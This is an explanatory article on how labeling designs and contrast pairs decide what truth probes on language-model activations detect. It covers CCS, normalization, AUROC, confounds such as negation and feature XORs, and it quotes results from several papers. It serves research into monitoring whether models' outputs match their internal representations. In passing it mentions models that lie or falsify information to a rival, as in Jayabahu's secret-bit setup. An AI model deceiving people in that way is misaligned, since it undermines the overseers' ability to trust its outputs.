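# How labels and contrast pairs determine what a truth probe detects

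## Probes, labels and the quantities they can confuse

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input and returns a score for whether a statement is true. Researchers train the probe without changing the language model. They need example texts and labels or constraints that specify what the probe should separate, which together make up the labeling design. The design matters because other properties of statements usually vary with truth. The true statements may also read more naturally, lack the word "not", or match the answers the model gives with most confidence, and a probe can score well by detecting any of these properties instead of truth.

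Truth probes are of interest because a model's output can differ from what it has learned. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, attribute this to training. A model trained to imitate human text can reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people can produce errors that the raters miss. They argue that scale alone probably won't fix this, since the fault lies in the training objective and not in the model's capabilities. Prompts can also lead some models to give wrong answers. When they placed a few wrongly answered questions ahead of the real one, the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, though most of the models they tried resisted this effect. Role-play can also change a model's answers. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do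 Models Believe What They Say?*, point out that a model can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, assert the opposite. They found that prompting a model to adopt a historical persona changed its statements far more than its truth-probe scores. If activations preserve what a model represents as true even when its output departs from it, a probe could catch falsehoods that nobody could spot from the output.

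### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. For a sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France.", researchers usually take the activation at the final token, here the full stop. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) explains that they do this because each token's activation can draw only on the text up to that point, so the last one can hold information about the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) adds experimental support. Replacing a false statement's end-of-sentence activations with those from a true statement shifted the model's output toward "true".

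A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Write h for the activation, μ for the average activation over the training texts and w for the vector of weights. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each training text has a label y, 1 for true and 0 for false. Fitting the probe means finding the w that minimizes the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which pushes p toward 1 on texts with label 1 and toward 0 on the rest. The resulting w is a candidate for a truth direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

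A mean-difference probe needs no search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ₊, and subtracts the average activation of the false ones, μ₋:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋

The score of a new statement is θ · (h − μ). Marks and Tegmark favor this simpler method because logistic regression looks for the best boundary, which need not be perpendicular to the truth direction. If another feature overlaps partly with truth in activation space, logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. To test whether this matters, Marks and Tegmark trained both kinds of probe on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In LLaMA-2-13B, the mean-difference direction moved the model's verdict 77% of the way from "false" to "true", while the logistic direction moved it 13%. The two probes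 had the same training labels and classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

Probes more flexible than linear ones are not clearly more accurate. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and another linear method were the most accurate probes, and small neural networks did worse.

### How to read an AUROC

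Accuracy depends on the score threshold that separates "true" from "false". AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four true–false pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means one no better than chance.

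A probe with an AUROC of 0.02 ranks the false statement above the true one in almost every pair, which it could not do without information related to truth. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.98, and in general reversal turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. For this reason, Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, warns against reading a below-chance score as evidence that a model no longer represents the truth. Poulis and colleagues found such scores in probes trained on affirmative city statements. From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements, but on negated versions of the same statements, those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0.

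### Three labeling designs

The sentence about Paris can serve as training material in three ways.

A researcher can build a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except for giving opposite answers to the same question, such as "Is the city of Paris in France? Yes" and "Is the city of Paris in France? No". Comparing the two activations largely cancels out the shared topic and phrasing, but not the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves. Normalization removes the average effect of these words by subtracting the mean activation of all "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no". An answer key can then supply the label, which in this example marks the "Yes" text as correct. Burns and colleagues fit a logistic regression to such labeled pairs and treat its accuracy as a ceiling for methods that don't use the key.

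Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses the same pairs, but without labels saying which member is true. It searches for a direction that gives the two members opposite, confident scores, such as 0.97 for the "Yes" text about Paris and 0.03 for the "No" text. The hope is that few features other than truth behave this consistently. Swapping the two scores would satisfy the objective equally well, so someone still has to decide whether a high score means "true" or "false".

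The most common design drops the pairs and attaches a binary label to each text. "The city of Paris is in France." gets a 1 and "The city of Paris is in Japan." gets a 0. The labels may come from a geographical database or from human raters. Alternatively, a researcher may tell the model to be honest in half of the texts and dishonest in the other half, then label each text by the instruction above it. In that case, the first sentence gets a 1 because it follows an instruction to be honest, and nobody checks whether it is true.

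### What a probe might be reading instead

External truth is a fact about the world, such as Paris being in France, and doesn't depend on what any model computes. Belief is what the model takes to be true, which in practice means what it asserts consistently when it has no reason to say otherwise. The two differ whenever a model is mistaken, and researchers can cause such mistakes on purpose. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used fine-tuning, a further round of training, to implant false facts in models. According to a summary by Sturgeon and colleagues, implanted beliefs can behave much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradict basic facts about the world stay brittle. When a model believes an implanted falsehood, a probe that detects belief and a probe that detects external truth should give different results for it.

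Answer confidence is how strongly the model favors an answer, right or wrong. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly computes 14 × 14 as 197 and, when asked whether its answer is correct, gives "Yes" a probability of 0.86. This second probability measures the model's self-judgement, which need not match the probability it originally gave to "197". The activations may also represent stated confidence separately from accuracy. Miao and Ungar, in work summarized in *Not One Belief* (2026), found that the direction for a model's stated confidence is almost at right angles to the direction that predicts its accuracy.

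Text likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to a string of words. Models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, but negation can reverse this. LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in", which completes a false sentence. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Polarity, whether a statement is affirmative or negated, is distinct from both likelihood and truth. For example, "The city of Paris is not in Australia." is negated and true.

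Salience is how much of the variation in the activations a feature accounts for, so it is a property of features rather than statements. A method that looks for the most salient feature will find truth only if truth is that feature. When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word of each sentence instead of the full stop, the main axes of variation sometimes captured the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

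Finally, a probe can confuse truth with compliance with an instruction. If a model is told to answer incorrectly and writes "Paris is in Egypt", it has complied by making a false statement. Marks and Tegmark exclude such cases from their definition of truth, but a probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty could still confuse the two.

### When the labels agree on every example

The table below shows how these quantities get confused. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the six statements about Paris, Tokyo and Hanoi and tests it on the two about Toronto. A 1 means yes and a 0 means no. The likelihood entries are assumptions for this example. They refer to the whole sentence, which "not" makes less likely because it is an unusual word after "The city of Paris is".

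| Use | Statement | True | Likely text | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The city of Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | The city of Paris is not in France. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | The city of Tokyo is not in Japan. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | The city of Hanoi is not in Vietnam. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
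| Held-out test | The city of Toronto is in Canada. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Held-out test | The city of Toronto is not in Canada. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New | The city of Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New | The city of Paris is in Japan. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A truth probe, a likelihood probe and a polarity probe, which only detects the word "not", all classify both Toronto statements correctly, and all three have a held-out accuracy of 100%. Only the last two rows distinguish them. On those rows, the truth probe has an AUROC of 1, the polarity probe has an AUROC of 0, and the likelihood probe has an AUROC of 0.5 because it scores both statements equally low.

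Labels that agree on every training example in this way are aliased. Let t be the truth label and a the rival label. The fitting procedure receives the labels only as ones and zeros, so if t = a for every training text, it returns the same w and the same scores for both labels. More training data of the same kind would not distinguish the two labels, and neither would a larger test set from the same source. Where the rival label is the exact opposite of truth, as polarity is in the last two rows, the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the rival label must add up to 1.

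Jayabahu, who studies the problem with a model that should report a secret bit to an ally and falsify it to a rival, claims only that the training labels cannot determine what the score means. The argument does not prove that activation space contains two distinct directions, and a real probe may well read a mixture. Adding examples on which the labels differ rules out that one alternative but not others. Some alternatives are hard to exclude even with good data. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

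Aliasing also occurs in published datasets. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the letters and words of true and false statements, without using a language model. On statements of the form "x is larger than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, wording alone gave 99% accuracy. A statement that opens with "ninety", for example, is nearly always true. When Garg applied the same classifier to "x is smaller than y", accuracy fell to 0%. Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe on LLaMA-2-13B scored 7% on the same transfer, which suggests that it too had learned something like "the first number is bigger". Wording does not explain every result, however. When trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on Spanish vocabulary, the wording classifier scored 49% and the published probes 97%.

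Before truth probes existed, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reveals something about the language model or has just learned the task. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can reproduce only by memorizing. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This result is one reason to prefer linear probes. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probing.

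Belinkov (2021) widened the criticism in *Probing Classifiers*, noting that a successful probe shows that a property correlates with the activations, but the model may not use that property. Belinkov also doubted that control tasks carry over easily from words to sentences, and recommended specially built datasets for properties of sentences. Truth is such a property, and the table shows why random labels would not be enough. A probe that detects "not" would do very well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look highly selective despite detecting the wrong quantity.

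A control can be more informative if it tests a specific rival explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on the activation's position in the reasoning, so the control shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC on average, so position alone doesn't explain their performance. A similar control for truth probes would vary polarity, likelihood or instructions while holding truth fixed, but it would test only the rival explanations that someone has thought to vary.

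## How contrast pairs are built and what they cancel

A contrast pair builds this kind of control into the training data, since subtracting one activation from the other should cancel whatever the two texts share. The subtraction removes many quantities that a probe could detect instead of truth, but a feature that the model combines with the answer word remains and looks just like truth.

### From a question to a difference vector

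A contrast pair starts with a question that has two mutually exclusive answers. Burns and colleagues took ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions, and rewrote every item so that only two answers were possible. They then appended each answer separately to the same prompt. For film reviews, the answers were "Positive" and "Negative" rather than "Yes" and "No".

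The model then processes both texts, giving an activation x₊ for the "Yes" text and x₋ for the "No" text. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations before the answer word are identical in the two texts, so their difference is zero. The activations therefore have to be taken at the answer word or a later token, such as a closing full stop.

Normalization comes next, to remove the average effect of the answer word. Let μ₊ be the average activation of all "Yes" texts and μ₋ that of all "No" texts:

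x̃₊ = x₊ − μ₊  and  x̃₋ = x₋ − μ₋

If the average activation for each kind of text were not subtracted, the two kinds would form separate clusters, and a probe could split them by the answer word alone. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but they consider that less essential. They compute the averages separately for each prompt and recompute them when they move a probe to a new dataset. The probe can't score a single question, because it needs averages from a batch of similar ones.

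The last step is to compute the difference vector, d = x̃₊ − x̃₋. This method is still in use. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, applied it to Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They score a claim by projecting d onto the probe's direction, and they normalize so that most of what remains in d should reflect whether the claim is correct.

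### What survives the subtraction

A simplified model of an activation shows how far that aim can succeed. Let s be +1 for a "Yes" text and −1 for a "No" text. Let a be +1 if the right answer to the question is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Let h be some other two-valued property of the question, such as +1 for a European city and −1 for an Asian one. Suppose that the activation is a sum of four vectors:

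x = s·u + h·v + (a·s)·t + (h·s)·w

The vector u represents the answer word and v represents the region. The product a·s is +1 when the text gives the right answer and −1 when it gives the wrong one, so t is the truth direction. The product h·s is +1 for a European city followed by "Yes" or an Asian city followed by "No", and w is the direction in which the model stores that combination, if it does. Real activations have many more terms.

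Suppose also that "Yes" is right for half of the questions and that half concern European cities. Across all "Yes" texts, the terms in h and a then average to zero, so μ₊ = u. In the same way, μ₋ = −u. Normalization removes u and leaves

x̃₊ = h·v + a·t + h·w

x̃₋ = h·v − a·t − h·w

The term h·v is the same in both, so the subtraction removes it:

d = 2a·t + 2h·w

The two surviving terms have the same form, so a method given only the unlabeled differences cannot determine whether a or h is the right answer.

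For example, suppose the four vectors lie along four separate axes, with lengths of 10 for u, 4 for v, 2 for t and 3 for w.

| Question | a | h | "Yes" activation | "No" activation | Difference after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | +1 | +1 | (10, 4, 2, 3) | (−10, 4, −2, −3) | (0, 0, 4, 6) |
| Is Paris in Japan? | −1 | +1 | (10, 4, −2, 3) | (−10, 4, 2, −3) | (0, 0, −4, 6) |
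| Is Tokyo in Japan? | +1 | −1 | (10, −4, 2, −3) | (−10, −4, −2, 3) | (0, 0, 4, −6) |
| Is Tokyo in France? | −1 | −1 | (10, −4, −2, −3) | (−10, −4, 2, 3) | (0, 0, −4, −6) |

The effect of the answer word, by far the largest in the raw activations, has cancelled, and so has the effect of the region alone. The remaining variation is ±4 along the truth axis and ±6 along the axis for the combination. A method that picks the direction of greatest spread will therefore pick the combination axis. Its classifier answers "Yes" to both questions about Paris and "No" to both about Tokyo (or the reverse), and gets two of four right. If t had length 3 and w length 2, the same method would have separated right from wrong perfectly.

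An answer key solves the problem in this example because a and h differ in two of the four rows. It would not help if the answer to every European question were "Yes" and the answer to every Asian question were "No". Then a would equal h in every row, the difference would be 2a·(t + w), and the labels would be aliased.

The derivation also assumed balanced answers. Write ā and h̄ for the averages of a and h over the training questions. Without the assumption, the difference is

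d = 2(a − ā)·t + 2(h − h̄)·w

If every training claim is false, then a and ā are both −1 and the truth term vanishes. For example, if we keep only the second and fourth rows of the table, the average "Yes" activation is (10, 0, −2, 0). This average includes the truth component, so normalization subtracts truth along with the answer word, leaving differences of (0, 0, 0, 6) and (0, 0, 0, −6). Each pair still contains one true and one false text, but the "Yes" text is always the false one, so truth can't be distinguished from the answer word.

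Milder imbalance weakens the truth term without removing it. If a share p of the claims is true, the variance along t is 4p(1 − p) times its balanced value. That is 36% of the balanced value when 90% of the claims are true, and about 4% when 99% are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists imbalanced training data as a hazard for methods like CCS, which assume balance. Normalizing within a group of questions that share the same h would remove w, because h − h̄ is zero within the group. Cluster normalization relies on this by normalizing within groups of similar activations.

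### Whether models store such combinations

The derivation shows only what would happen if w existed. One example comes from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects that Burns and colleagues also used. A typical item states that a bar closed, offers "It was crowded" and "It was 3 AM" as possible causes, and ends with "choice 1" or "choice 2". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) looked for the directions in Llama-2-7B along which the two members of such pairs were most consistently opposed. The leading direction followed sentiment, with high values when the chosen option described something bad, such as guests going hungry, and low values when it described something pleasant. The second direction predicted the right choice with 70% accuracy.

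This fits the formula exactly. The question determines which of the two options is gloomier (h), and the answer word selects one of them (s), so the sentiment of the selected option is h·s. That sentiment would be useful for a language model to track. It is less obvious that a model would combine the answer word with an unrelated property.

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested this second possibility. The XOR, or "exclusive or", of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. If the features are coded as +1 and −1, their product is −1 in exactly those cases, so h·s carries the same information as an XOR. If linear probes can read two features, then in simple cases a linear probe can also read whether both are present or whether at least one is. But no straight boundary in the plane of the two features separates the cases where their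 XOR is true from those where it is false. When the four combinations are equally common, a probe for "at least one" gives the correct XOR value for three of them, so only accuracy above 75% suggests that the model has a separate direction for the XOR.

Rohin Shah argued, in a discussion of CCS, that language models would have such directions even without an obvious use for them. Marks found this implausible and set out to refute it. The test used true and false statements about cities, some of them negated. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". In LLaMA-2-13B, linear probes could read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not", which has no natural meaning. Marks then centered the activations of negated and affirmative statements separately, subtracting each group's own mean, as normalization does for "Yes" and "No" texts. Probes could no longer read "contains not", but they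 could still read its XOR with the speaker and its XOR with truth. In every case Marks tried, probes read XORs with perfect or near-perfect accuracy.

The XOR probe might have succeeded just because the activations have many dimensions, regardless of what the model had learned. To check, Marks shuffled the network's weights and repeated the experiment. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", but the XOR probe no longer beat the 75% baseline. So the XOR direction seems to depend on what the model learned in training, though Marks remained unsure why it arises.

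Commenters raised several doubts. One tried a similar test on another model, using Amazon reviews instead of city statements and 100,000 training examples. Probes for the speaker and for the review's sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but the probe for their XOR reached at most 75%, which a probe could achieve by detecting only "either". The commenter called this result preliminary and low-confidence. Another reported that in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, XOR accuracy passed 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training.

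The dataset was also small. Marks had 1,500 statements of each polarity, while the activations have 5,120 numbers, and some probes on the shuffled network scored well below 50%. Marks agreed that a small dataset could cause this. If "India" appears mostly in true statements in the training part, it must appear mostly in false ones in the rest, where a probe that picked up the word will do worse than chance. A rerun on 10,000 inputs, which ended in "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", was mainly a check that more data removed these scores. Marks thought a proper follow-up would need features that do not come down to a single word. The experiments therefore show that arbitrary combinations occur in at least one capable model, but not how common they are.

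A feature's prominence matters as much. In Marks's data, the word "not" lay along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, and the speaker's name along the third, while their XOR appeared only from the sixth onward. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a partial explanation, using a small network trained to compute whether pairs of inputs are both on. Both a single input and the XOR of two inputs could be read from the network's neurons, but the largest weight needed was about 13 for the XOR and 4 for the single input. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it favors single features over their XORs.

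This protects an ordinary probe better than one trained on contrast pairs. Normalization and subtraction remove the simple features, leaving only combinations of features for the probe to detect. Truth is one of these, a combination of the right answer with the answer word. One commenter on the post suggested that truth may still stand out because it is useful to the model, which would give it a longer vector than an accidental XOR.

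Marks also pointed to a simpler explanation for some of the original CCS results. In a film-review pair, whether the review contains "great", combined with whether the proposed answer is "Positive", is a good predictor of whether the text is correct. A probe could therefore be accurate on a small model that represents such word combinations but doesn't represent truth.

### The top principal component of the differences

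If the pairs already cancel most of what is irrelevant, a simple method should be enough to find what remains. The simplest candidate is the top principal component of the difference vectors, the direction along which they vary most. Projecting each difference onto this direction and splitting the results at zero gives a classifier. As with CCS, someone still has to decide which side means "Yes".

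Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the top principal component of the differences on the same pairs. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy and the top component 70.1%. A third method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters, reached 70.2%. Since guessing gives 50%, the top component achieves about 95% of CCS's improvement over chance (20.1 points out of 21.2). The CCS objective therefore adds little on average, and most of the performance comes from the pairs.

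The similarity has a mathematical reason. Let y₊ and y₋ be the projections of x̃₊ and x̃₋ onto some direction. The variance of their difference is

Var(y₊ − y₋) = Var(y₊) + Var(y₋) − 2·Cov(y₊, y₋)

The first two terms are large when the scores are spread out, which is similar to favoring confident answers. The last term adds to the total when y₊ and y₋ move in opposite directions, which is similar to favoring consistent answers. The CCS loss also favors confidence and consistency, so finding a principal component of pair differences is roughly like optimizing the CCS objective.

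However, the match is not close everywhere. Schouten and Bloem compared the methods in Llama-2-7B at two positions, the answer token and the full stop after it. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the CCS values are medians of 30 runs.

| Dataset | CCS, answer token | Top component, answer token | CCS, full stop | Top component, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 |
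| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 |
| Film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 |

At the full stop, the top component falls close to chance on three datasets where CCS still does well. The differences still contained the information, but in later components. For cities, the second component classified 97% of the pairs correctly, and for number comparisons the fourth reached 94%. Schouten and Bloem think the top component probably followed a direction with high overall variance. The formula allows this, because a large enough spread in the first two terms can outweigh weak opposition in the third. So the probe's success depends mostly on the pairs when the activation comes from the answer word, where the two texts differ most directly, but one token later it can depend on the choice of method.

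### Matched statements and a control for negation

Contrast pairs vary the answer while keeping the question fixed. Controlled changes to the question as well can help detect a probe that has found w instead of t. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) made such changes in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, using matched pairs of one harmful and one safe statement. Some pairs are rephrasings with opposed content, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". Others differ only by the word "not". Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", so each pair produces four texts and, after CCS training, four scores.

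A probe that had found a topic feature, such as whether a statement concerns women, would give both statements the same scores. Sadiekh and colleagues' Contradiction Index detects this. It is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If the safe statement gets 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one gets 0.14 and 0.86, the index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. If a topic probe gave both statements 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", the index would be about 0.85.

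Their other measure, Polar Consistency, compares scores that should match. The safe statement with "Yes" should score the same as the harmful one with "No", and the safe statement with "No" should score the same as the harmful one with "Yes". The measure averages the two squared gaps and is negative if the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts favor different statements. Values near zero are good, but a probe that scores every text 0.5 also gets zero, so the measure is of little use without accuracy.

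Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, DeBERTa, Llama 3 and Gemma. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Models with instruction tuning or training on related tasks, such as detecting hate speech, tended to give more accurate and less contradictory results than their base versions.

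The dataset contains 625 negated pairs. "Not" occurs in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so the word alone does not distinguish them. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the form of the sentences but destroys the opposition between them. In the larger models, this changed the Contradiction Index by 0.322 on average and Polar Consistency by 0.274, while switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.073 and 0.030. The comparison covers only models that reached an accuracy of at least 62.5% in some group of layers, since the scores of the others carry little signal.

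The control rules out a probe that responds to any extra token in the place of "not", but not one that responds to "not" combined with a charged word such as "inferior", because replacing "not" also removes that combination. A larger ambiguity remains because the safe statement is always the one that a well-behaved model should affirm. If h stands for harmlessness, then a = h in every pair, and the difference is again 2a·(t + w). A probe for what the model represents as true and a probe for what it has learned to treat as acceptable would therefore produce the same scores on these data. Separating them would require statements that are harmless but false, or offensive but true.

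## The contrast-consistent search objective and what it leaves undetermined

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labeled answers, using the logical rule that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a question. Burns and colleagues turned this rule into a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible. Truth satisfies the rule, but so do many other features, and the loss alone does not determine which of them the probe will detect.

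### The two losses

Let p₊ be the probe's score for the "Yes" text and p₋ its score for the "No" text. Each score is σ(θ · x̃ + b), where x̃ is the normalized activation, θ the vector of weights and b a constant. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²

confidence = min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a score of 0.5. The confidence term penalizes this solution, because it is small only if at least one of the scores is close to 0. The confidence term would not be enough by itself either, since it is zero for a probe that scores every text 0.

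| "Yes" score | "No" score | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that gives every text the same score reaches its lowest loss, 0.2, when that score is 0.4. Any probe that has learned something useful should have a loss below 0.2.

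Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average the two estimates that "Yes" is right:

p̃ = ½[p₊ + (1 − p₋)]

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give p̃ = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) points out that p̃ exceeds 0.5 exactly when p₊ is larger than p₋, which happens exactly when θ · (x̃₊ − x̃₋) is positive. The answer therefore depends only on the difference vector. A probe that scores the two texts 0.9 and 0.8 also answers "Yes", even though it rates two contradictory statements as probably true.

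Partly for this reason, Fry and colleagues advise against reading the scores as probabilities. Using yes/no questions about text passages, they trained CCS probes on UnifiedQA, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. The encoder probe gave more confident scores than the decoder probe, but its accuracy was 52.3%, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

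The top two rows of the table have the same loss and opposite answers, so the loss cannot determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues choose the reading that is more accurate on the test set, which requires labels. They also describe a method that needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group where the probe puts this combined statement is the false one, provided that the model can evaluate such combinations. Researchers still tend to use labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, for example, picks the reading with the higher AUROC.

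### The original results

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They compared it with calibrated prompting, which picks the answer to which the model assigns a higher probability, after shifting the threshold so that each answer gets half the predictions. The table shows accuracy in percent. The average excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

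| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

CCS beat prompting by 4 points on average and fell 12.5 points short of the supervised probe. Almost two-thirds of the combined gain over prompting came from T5. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for prompting. The probes also worked on new tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so they had learned more than a quirk of the reviews.

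The test with misleading prompts bears more directly on whether a probe can find knowledge that a model's output does not express. Burns and colleagues put a list of wrong answers before the real question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of calibrated prompting in UnifiedQA by 9.5 points, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

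However, Burns and colleagues found that a list with correct answers had a similar effect, so the list with errors may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual text rather than because the model imitated the errors. The result also depends on which activations the probe reads. The figures for CCS come from the encoder. On the decoder's activations, which are closer to the output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as prompting's did. They did not test CCS on models that lie deliberately because they knew of no suitable setup.

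A less prominent experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS does more than recover the model's output. DeBERTa is trained to fill in hidden words, so when no word is hidden, its output mostly repeats the input. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon reviews with no words hidden and put the proposed answer before the review rather than at the end. CCS was 93.7% accurate, while their best method using the model's output was 71.6% accurate.

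### What random probes achieve

The 50% expected from guessing is too low a baseline for an average accuracy of 71.2%, because the test labels are used to choose the better of two readings of a probe's output. A probe that is right 35% of the time therefore counts as 65% accurate. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured this effect with probes left at their random starting weights. These untrained probes averaged 75% on some easy datasets.

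Fry and colleagues tested the same baseline on five datasets, using four sets of activations from three models. Average accuracy was 63.9% for random probes, 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for supervised probes. CCS was 21.1 points better than guessing but only 7.2 points better than a random direction, so its training can account for only about a third of its advantage over guessing. Most of the 7.2-point gain came from UnifiedQA's decoder, where accuracy rose from 62.9% with random probes to 83.1% with CCS. In GPT-Neo, CCS did slightly worse than random directions.

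The algebra of contrast pairs explains how an untrained probe can do so well. If normalization and subtraction removed everything except truth, the difference vector would be d = 2a·t, where t is the truth direction and a is +1 or −1 depending on the right answer. The probe classifies each question by the sign of θ · d = 2a(θ · t). Unless θ is exactly perpendicular to t, this sign matches a on every question or is its opposite on every question, and choosing which sign stands for which answer corrects the reversal. In this ideal case, practically every random probe would be perfect. The accuracy of random probes therefore indicates how well the pairs have isolated one feature, and it comes from the pairs rather than the CCS loss.

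In a comment on Roger's post, Burns accepted the baseline but disputed that CCS beats it only modestly, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. Burns also took the success of random directions as a sign that truth is salient, and doubted that they would do as well on most models and datasets. Fry and colleagues later reported a lower average for random directions, which supports that doubt, though CCS also had a smaller lead in their tests.

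Roger also tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. Roger trained 20 probes one after another, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy decreased only slightly over the sequence. In UnifiedQA, for instance, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second. Roger concluded that activations contain many truth-like directions and that finding the one that represents the model's beliefs might be hard.

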